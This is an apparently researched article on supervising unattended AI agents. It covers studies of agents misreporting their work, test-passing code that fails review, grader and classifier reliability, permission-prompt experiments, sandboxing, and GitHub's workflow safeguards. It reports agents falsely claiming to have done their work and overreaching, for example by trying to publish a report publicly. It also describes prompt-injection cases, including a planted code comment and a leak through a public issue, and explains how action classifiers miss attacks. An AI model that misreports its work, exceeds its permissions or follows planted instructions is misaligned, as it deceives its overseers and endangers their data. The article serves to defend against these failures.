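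Guo and colleagues made sure that something went wrong in every task, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents misreport in ordinary work. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was neutral and the other added an inducement to misreport, such as a deadline, a reward, conflicting demands or weak checking.

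In the neutral versions of long tasks with several stages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what had happened in 1.5% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 58%. In the neutral versions of coding tasks, the rates were 1.6% and 20%. With an inducement, the rates on the long tasks rose to 48% and 83%. One inducement was a system that, like many real quality gates, checked only whether the attachments were complete and accepted the agent's statement that it had done its review.

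Averaged over all nine models, the rates with an inducement were 37% for coding and 87% for long tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the coding rate was lower because tests expose a false claim immediately. They didn't test that explanation separately, but if it is right, tests reduce false reports as well as catching bad work.

### Work that passes the tests and fails review

Tests are better evidence than the agent's report, and people trust them more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. METR has twice measured how reliable that assumption is.

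In August 2025, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and checked its work with tests written by the projects' developers. The agent passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and found none fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The staff estimated that fixing a test-passing pull request would take 26 minutes on average, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. The sample of four is very small, and METR's staff judged the pull requests rather than the projects' maintainers.

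In the larger comparison, from March 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software issues. They also reviewed human patches, without knowing which were which. Since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for style, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

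The tests rarely rejected valid work. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where this had happened. On this benchmark, then, the tests gave strong evidence that a patch was bad when it failed, but only weak evidence that it was good when it passed.

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. A scheduled agent is often in much the same position, though, with one attempt per run unless the owner builds in a loop like Outcomes. The newest model in METR's comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

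The gap can be even wider when the work depends on judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing credits for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a software bug, extended a deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering.

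The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a six-point scale. One got a 2, "Reject", and the other a 1, "Strong Reject". The agents had tried sensible ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon, and presented the failures as findings. Every experiment had run properly, so no test of the engineering would have caught these problems. Both of the agents' papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a one-line script could have detected.

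The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders had their own approach to defend and knew that an AI had written the work. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. The result has little bearing on a job that corrects option names in a manual, but it matters more for one that writes a weekly analysis of why customers are leaving, where the charts can all be right and the conclusion still unfounded. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation by the agents, which had abandoned their more marketable claims when the data went against them.

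### How far can an owner trust a grader?

One of the agents' graders in that experiment was a separate model call that received only the finished paper and a conference review form, much like the grader in Outcomes. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among minor complaints, and the agents gave them all about the same weight and responded mostly by adding caveats. One of the outside reviewing tools they consulted recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

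Kirgis and colleagues point out that this record doesn't establish the grader's accuracy. Both papers deserved rejection, so a grader that rejected everything would have had the same record. ABC Legal's 98% agreement doesn't establish accuracy either, because a grader that accepted everything could score as high if nearly all the work was acceptable.

Xu and colleagues compared their grader, Claude Fable 5, with 20 volunteers on 100 sampled cases, with five volunteers judging each case. The grader agreed with the volunteers' combined verdict 97% of the time, though with only 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%. The grader's task was fairly easy because it had the facts of each case and had to decide whether the agent's statements matched them. A grader for the documentation job has to find the facts in the code first. The 97% is therefore good evidence that a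 model can compare a report with a known record, but weak evidence that it can tell whether a manual is accurate.

A grader might also favour work from its own model. Neither of the deception studies was designed to measure this, but each used a judge related to some of the models it tested. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge eleven models, including GPT-5 itself. In the tasks with a nonexistent document, the judge found no unreported failures by GPT-5, but rates of 42.5% to 82.5% for the other ten models. Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5's result to OpenAI's training against deception. GPT-5 scored exactly the average in the tasks with a broken reading tool, so the judge can't have been uniformly lenient towards it. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 judged three other Claude models and found more misreporting in them than in almost any competitor on neutral coding and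 long tasks. This is evidence against strong favouritism towards related models, but it doesn't rule out a milder form, which would only show up if people judged each model's work separately.

An owner can get a more relevant figure by testing the grader on the job's own past work. The documentation team could take twenty old pull requests that the editor merged, plant one false sentence in each of ten, and run the grader on all twenty without marking the altered ones. The team would measure the share of planted errors it catches separately from the share of good pull requests it rejects, because an overall agreement rate combines the two. Ten planted errors are too few to give a precise rate, but they are enough to expose a grader that approves everything.

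### Two checks with the same blind spot

A second check can catch many of the errors that the first one misses. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors over a year and the first check catches 80 of them. If the second check also catches 80% of errors, and its misses are unrelated to the first check's, it will catch 16 of the remaining 20 and let 4 through. The combined miss rate is then the product of the two miss rates, 20% × 20% = 4%.

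Multiplying the two miss rates works only if the misses are unrelated. Otherwise, the share of errors that both checks miss is the first check's miss rate times the share of those misses that the second check also misses. If 15 of the first check's 20 misses come from a misunderstanding that the second check shares, both checks miss those 15 errors, nearly four times the 4 expected from multiplying the miss rates. The second check still catches 80 of 100 errors on its own, so measuring each check separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

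| Second check | Errors it catches alone | Errors both checks miss | Errors caught together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 80 | 4 | 96 |
| Shares 15 of the first check's 20 misses | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| Shares all 20 misses | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Weaker, but with unrelated misses | 50 | 10 | 90 |

The numbers are invented, but the concern applies directly to Outcomes. According to Nowicki and Bhat, the platform gives the grader the same model and tools as the agent whose work it grades. The grader has a separate context and can't see the agent's reasoning, which removes one source of shared error, but both can still make mistakes that come from the model itself. The 2024 figure in the charging brief may be an example. If the model's training data made 2024 look like the latest year with full results, the writer and the grader would both have taken the figure as current. The published record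 doesn't show whether this happened. Shared tools can also cause shared errors. If the environment blocks a site, a working link to it will look broken to the agent and probably to its grader. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of setups with several agents.

As the last row of the table shows, a weaker check can add more than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons. For the documentation team, a script that runs every code sample in the manual may be more useful than another grader that uses the same model, even though the script can't check the surrounding text. A grader that uses a different company's model might also help, though models trained on similar material may make some of the same mistakes. The team can test whether its checks miss the same errors by planting errors and recording which ones each check misses, not just how many.

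## Why is approval of each step being dropped, and what replaces it?

Step approval is meant to stop actions that a check on the finished result would catch too late, such as deleting a database. Scheduled jobs mostly run without it because nobody is there to give approval. But people who are present while an agent works are also giving it up, and the largest published experiment suggests that their approval stopped very little.

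### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more. The study counts *turns*, stretches of work that end when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%. According to Anthropic, users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent work on its own step in when it goes wrong.

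That is plausible, but the figures compare users with different amounts of experience, who may also differ in other ways. The auto-approval data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as another possible reason for the extra interruptions.

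Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it, and on the most complex ones it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% were about a vague request, and 12% were about missing passwords or access.

A scheduled run gives the owner no chance to approve steps, interrupt the agent or clarify the instructions. If the owner first tries the job in conversation, every question the agent asks points to something missing from the saved instructions.

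Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It expects such a rule to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and prefers to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer restrictions on them, and its evidence comes from people who were at the keyboard. That evidence gives some support for replacing approval with supervision, but little for dropping approval without a substitute, which is what happens on an unattended overnight run unless the owner adds other controls.

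### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so approving is usually the right answer, and the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see how people respond to a permission prompt they should refuse. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

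The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even early on, the testers missed about five in six, so fatigue explains only part of the result and shorter sessions would leave most of the problem in place.

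Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the classifier and the testers both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither stopped 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
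| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate, since Anthropic doesn't give one), adding human review would require people to answer about 175,000 prompts for each dangerous command they stopped that the classifier had missed.

The person adds so little partly because the two checks tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Presumably the commands that got past the classifier looked more harmless to people too.

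Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of that difference is probably taste, because users can reject a safe plan for being clumsy. But users also judge a plan against what they want done, which they know well. For a permission prompt, they have to judge whether a line of code is safe, often while thinking about something else. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which people choose what to build and leave the method to the agent.

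A scheduled job's saved definition is the closest thing it has to a plan. If people scrutinize plans better than single commands, a colleague's time is better spent reading that definition before the first run than approving commands during it.

Many users had also found ways around the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. For those users, the realistic alternative to a classifier was no check.

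### How much weight can the study bear?

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it chose the task, the commands and the measure. It published the results on the day it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its paid plans. The same article says that staff at business customers ship about 25% more pull requests with auto mode. None of this makes the counts wrong.

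The setting probably lowered the testers' score, because they weren't working on their own code and a mistake in a test environment had no consequences for them. An engineer looking at a command that would wipe her own company's customer records has more reason to read it. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used, so the 1,053 sessions may have tested the classifier on far fewer distinct problems.

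The test's setup may also have raised the classifier's score. Someone had swapped in the dangerous command, so it didn't arise from the tester's task. Real agents more often go wrong by taking a sensible task too far, which is harder to detect. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases of such overreach by agents that the company's own staff were using. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

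The experiment also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The engineering article partly fills this gap by reporting that, among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That rate is low, but a nightly run with 100 actions that reach the classifier would still have about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken block. Most mistaken blocks lead only to a retry, because the agent is told the reason and usually finds another way.

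False alarms also make some of Anthropic's customer evidence hard to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with only 26 checked actions would include a block even if none of the actions was dangerous.

Anthropic's comparison from real use covers only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and it relies on a model's grades for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

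These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. The article doesn't give those rates. If the safety systems flagged a hypothetical 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

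There is strong evidence that people who answer dozens of prompts a day let most dangerous commands through. The evidence that auto mode makes agents safer in real use is weaker, and none of it covers a specialist who carefully reviews one important change. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The engineering article says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who already approves every action carefully.

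### Overreach, mistakes and planted instructions

An agent can take a harmful action for several reasons, and the controls that replace approval don't handle them all equally well. In an *overeager* action, the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow. During one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as deleting something it takes for a test copy when other people are using it. Anthropic's engineers also consider that a model might pursue a goal of its own, though they said they weren't seeing this in practice when they wrote the article.

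The main threat to an unattended agent that reads outside text is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a code comment. The agent may follow them because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. It has to infer which sentences are its owner's instructions, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

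Suppose the `product` repository in the documentation example accepts code from outside contributors. One of them adds a comment asking any AI that reads the file to copy an internal settings file into the manual. A technical writer would find this odd and report it. The agent will probably ignore it, but the job runs every week, so the attacker can keep trying with new wording. If one attempt works, the agent will open the settings file at five in the morning, when nobody is watching.

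*GitInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents in software pipelines, uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together leave an agent exposed. The agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The documentation job meets all three if `product` is private and `manual` is public, because it reads private code, some of that code comes from strangers, and anyone can see the pull requests it opens.

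To prevent the theft, the team has to remove one of the three conditions. The job requires the code, and refusing outside contributions would be a lot to give up for a better manual. The third condition is probably the easiest to remove. The agent could open its pull requests in a private copy of the manual, and the editor could publish the corrections from there.

A prompt-injected agent can also do harm without stealing anything. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists flooding a project with pointless issues and adding objectionable links as examples. A manual is an attractive place to add such links because customers trust the download links in it.

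### Narrow permissions and closed environments

The simplest replacement for approval is to make the harmful action impossible, so that no model has to judge the request. If the agent's access key doesn't permit deleting a repository, the service refuses the request whether the agent misread the task, overreached or followed instructions in an attacker's comment.

To set permissions this narrowly, the owner goes through each step of the job. The documentation agent needs to read `product`, propose changes to `manual` and write to a single issue in the tracker. It doesn't need to change `product`, merge anything or read the sales database the owner once connected for another purpose.

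Letting an agent read private data is dangerous if the agent can also publish, though owners tend to worry more about what an agent can change. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security used a public issue to make a GitHub agent reveal private data in a public comment. The agent could do this because its owner had also given it read access to private repositories. A documentation agent should therefore be able to read only the two repositories it works with.

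Isolation limits what the agent can reach from the computer it runs on. GitHub's engineers assume that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and send data through channels nobody intended. They put the agent in a *container*, a closed-off part of the machine, and route its internet traffic through a firewall that allows only approved addresses. Other containers hold the keys for the language model and outside services. The agent reaches those services through these containers and never gets the keys, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

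Isolation takes work to maintain because a coding agent needs compilers, software libraries and the project's own scripts, and each new tool may need another opening in the container. Anthropic's engineers describe isolation as safe but laborious for this reason, and GitHub's engineers call it a trade-off between security and usefulness. A weekly job is easier to maintain because it needs roughly the same tools every time, so the owner can set up the container once and adjust it when a run fails.

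Even a well-isolated agent can misuse the access its job requires. An agent allowed to edit the manual can add a false sentence to it, and one allowed to open pull requests can include private code in them.

### A classifier for each action

Fixed rules can't settle every case, because the same command may be fine in one job and harmful in another. Pushing code to a private repository is routine, for example, but pushing it to a public one is a leak. An action classifier is meant to make this distinction during the run, without a person having to approve the step.

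In Claude Code, most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where the version history makes changes easy to undo. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to other services. Anthropic's engineering article describes a version that works in two stages. A quick filter first gives a yes-or-no result and errs towards blocking, so it stops 8.5% of harmless actions. The classifier then reasons at more length about the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of real overreach that it misses from 6.6% to 17%.

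The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions planted in a file don't reach it directly. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for this. The engineers also tried giving the classifier the explanations and the material, but it was worse at catching overreach.

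More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover irreversible deletion, sending data outside, weakening security settings and bypassing review, for example by pushing changes straight to a project's main branch. A separate filter screens what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection attempt. After repeated blocks, the run stops or waits for a person.

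In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Vague instructions therefore weaken the classifier as well as the agent. "Keep the repositories tidy" could seem to permit almost any deletion, whereas the classifier can check an action against a definite rule such as "Never edit `product`".

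Anthropic has since had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that got through, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo built these attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

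Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack without it, with an average failure rate of 0.09% when permission checks were off. Also, if repeating a scenario ten times adds little information, the result amounts to 0 failures in 72, and the true failure rate for such scenarios could still be as high as about 4%.

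The OpenAI results from the same test are better evidence that checking actions helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic reviewer turned on. The reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The test is less reliable as a comparison between companies. Anthropic paid for it, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out any protection built into the companies' browser extensions.

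None of these classifiers checks whether the work is correct. If the documentation agent changes "half a minute" to "two minutes" when the correct answer is one minute, the change never reaches the classifier because it is an ordinary edit inside the project folder.

### The documentation job on GitHub

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent can only request changes to the repository. A separate program checks the requests and carries out those the owner has allowed in advance.

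To move the documentation job there, the team would put a file in the `manual` repository that contains the agent's instructions and, above them, its permissions and allowed outputs. The team also has to supply a key that can read `product`. The central settings could look like this:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
  pull-requests: read

safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    draft: true
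    max: 1
    reviewers: [manual-editor]
  create-issue:
    max: 1
  add-comment:
    target: 212
    max: 1
```

The first block gives the agent read access only. The second lists its *safe outputs*, the kinds of change it may request. These are one draft pull request, one new issue for a question to the editor, and one comment on issue 212, the "Manual check log" in this example. The issue number is needed because the system would otherwise try to comment on the issue that triggered the run, and a weekly run isn't triggered by an issue.

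On Monday, the agent works through the job's usual steps in its container, on its own copy of the manual, so nothing in the real repository changes yet. When the agent finishes, the system saves the agent's edits as a patch, along with its requests to open a pull request and add a log comment.

According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a second job then sends the agent's instructions, requests and patch to a separate model call, which checks them for signs of prompt injection, leaked passwords and malicious code. If the check finds any, or breaks down, the system writes nothing. By default the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, so both may miss the same problems, but the team can add an ordinary program that scans for passwords.

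A third job has permission to write, but no AI agent runs in it. It checks the agent's requests against the settings and fixed limits, which by default allow a patch to change up to 100 files and be up to 1,024 kilobytes in size. It then applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request. If a prompt injection made the agent ask to close every issue in the repository, the request would fail because closing issues isn't on the list of allowed actions.

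The team would have to adapt a few things. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists built-in outputs for the issue trackers Jira and Linear but not for Slack, so the sample settings name the editor as a reviewer, and the review request replaces the Slack notice. If last week's pull request is still open, the agent can't comment on it, because its only permitted comment goes to the log. It can record a short message in the run's history instead.

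GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that the system rejects patches that change certain protected files, including a repository's main README, because other agents often read these files as instructions. If the README mentions the old `--format` option and the agent corrects it along with six other pages, the system rejects the whole patch. The team can either leave the README out of the agent's patches or have the system open an issue for a person to review when a patch changes a protected file.

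Pull requests created this way also don't start the repository's automatic tests by default. A team that moved its job to GitHub would see no test results beside the pull request until it configured an extra key. The editor could easily take the absence of a red warning to mean that the tests had passed.

By default, if the system can't create the pull request, it cancels the other outputs, including the log comment, so the next run picks up the same code changes.

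The design limits which kinds of change can leave the run, but a permitted change can still contain something harmful. The leak that Noma found went out through a comment, a type of output the workflow's owner had allowed. GitHub's *Security Architecture* acknowledges that overly broad settings can defeat the protections. GitHub cleans some outside text before the agent reads it, for example by removing hidden control characters and links to unapproved sites. An instruction in plain English contains neither, so it would not be removed.

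When GitHub launched the technical preview in February 2026, it said pull requests from these workflows were never merged automatically and people must always review them. Its November documentation lists merging as an experimental output, available once a pull request meets the owner's conditions, so human approval is now a setting. The documentation team can still require the editor's approval by leaving merging off its list of outputs. The agent can't easily add it, because the settings file is in a protected folder. A colleague in a hurry could, so the team should also require a second person to approve changes to that file.

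## How well do people catch errors in finished work?

The editor's approval protects the manual only if she notices when a correction is wrong. There are good reasons to expect people to be better at this than at answering permission prompts, where the testers hired by Anthropic let 86% of dangerous commands through. The editor makes one decision instead of dozens, and she can see the whole result and read it when it suits her. She also knows her subject, which people asked to approve a shell command often don't.

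Reviewing an agent's work after a run is too late to stop anything the agent did during it. Reviewers can also miss what the agent failed to do, because a pull request shows only the edits it made. If the agent made seven good corrections and missed an eighth, the reviewer can't tell that from the pull request.

### What developers check and what they skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

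The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, and hardly any of them watched it while it ran. They listed forbidden actions and kept a file of standing instructions, which one developer called "the most important asset". They also drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. They did this largely to save themselves work at the end.

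Nobody drafts a new plan before each run of a scheduled job, so all of this preparation goes into the saved definition. One developer learned not to leave an agent entirely alone because it made a technical decision in one place and a conflicting one hours later. A weekly job could make conflicting decisions from one run to the next.

How closely the developers reviewed the result depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because they hadn't written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. After each correction, they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed other parts of it.

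Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers took to cope:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They read the test results instead of the code.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists or diagrams, some of which the agent had produced for the purpose.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

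The last of these is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and reviewing large amounts of code probably does require some of them. But all four can miss the same kind of error. For example, they would all miss a wrong time limit if the documentation agent had a sensible plan, passed its tests and wrote a clear summary. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because they record only what developers said they did. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review than a long overnight run.

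### A better display didn't catch more errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice an agent's mistakes. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web and logs its steps. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Eight said they would want to leave the agent working and review the result later. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct figure. In another task, the participant believed a log that listed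 three items in a shopping cart when the cart contained two.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each type of summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

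Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart, which showed little except the process, did worst. But participants also found it hard to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log and added highlights and links between them. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the results were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new interface, a difference of two correct judgments out of 48. Readers can also calculate from the published averages how many of the wrong results people caught.

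| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct result (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. It may have helped them find errors faster, but with 13 cases in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

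The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people felt less sure about the wrong results they accepted than about the correct ones, but with the new interface they felt about equally sure of both. A team using the new interface could therefore no longer rely on reviewers' doubts to decide when to get a second opinion.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to this false confidence. The checklist made the agent's report easier to read but no more reliable, because the researchers prepared the marks by hand to match the agent's own account. If the log wrongly listed a step as complete, the checklist showed it as complete too.

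The detection rate for the documentation job could be higher or lower than the study's 54% (13 of 24). An editor knows her own manual, while the participants had about five minutes for questions someone else had chosen. But the participants knew they were looking for errors, they could use a browser to redo the task, and half of the results were wrong. An editor who has approved twenty good pull requests in a row probably checks the next one less carefully.

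### Why a merge rate is not an error rate

Public code repositories offer much larger samples. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 71% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev, a dataset collected from GitHub. The rate was 84% for documentation and 55% for performance improvements. The documentation rate doesn't mean that agents get 16% of those changes wrong.

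A project may decline a pull request for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change of priorities. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. If the same share applied to the 29% of pull requests that projects hadn't merged, clear failures would make up about 10% of the total.

METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Merged work can also be bad. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a code-quality scanner on 1,210 bug fixes by agents that projects had already merged, and concluded that a merge doesn't reliably indicate good code. The scanner looks for quality problems, so its results don't show whether the fixes worked.

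Sometimes nobody reviews a change. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent pull requests without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human ones. Agpull requests still had a shorter median time to merge than human ones in every month. A recorded review doesn't guarantee that a person read the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing, and people often steered the agent instead of independently checking its work.

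A revert, which undoes a merged change, is a more direct sign of error. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and compared five coding agents with people working in some of the same repositories.

| Author | Share merged | Merged changes later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
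| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Projects merged a far smaller share of Copilot's pull requests than of people's, but reverted a similar share of what they merged, perhaps because reviewers had filtered out the bad work. The agents also had different tasks, so the table is not a ranking of their skill.

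The revert rate is also an imperfect measure of errors. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched for commit messages that looked like reverts. This method may count the reversal of an unrelated change to the same file, and it misses errors that someone fixed with an ordinary edit or that nobody noticed. If the editor approves a wrong time limit and no customer complains, the change counts as a success on both measures.

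The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may do better or worse. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev doesn't separate work an agent started on its own from work a person requested. None of these rates is specific to scheduled agents.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

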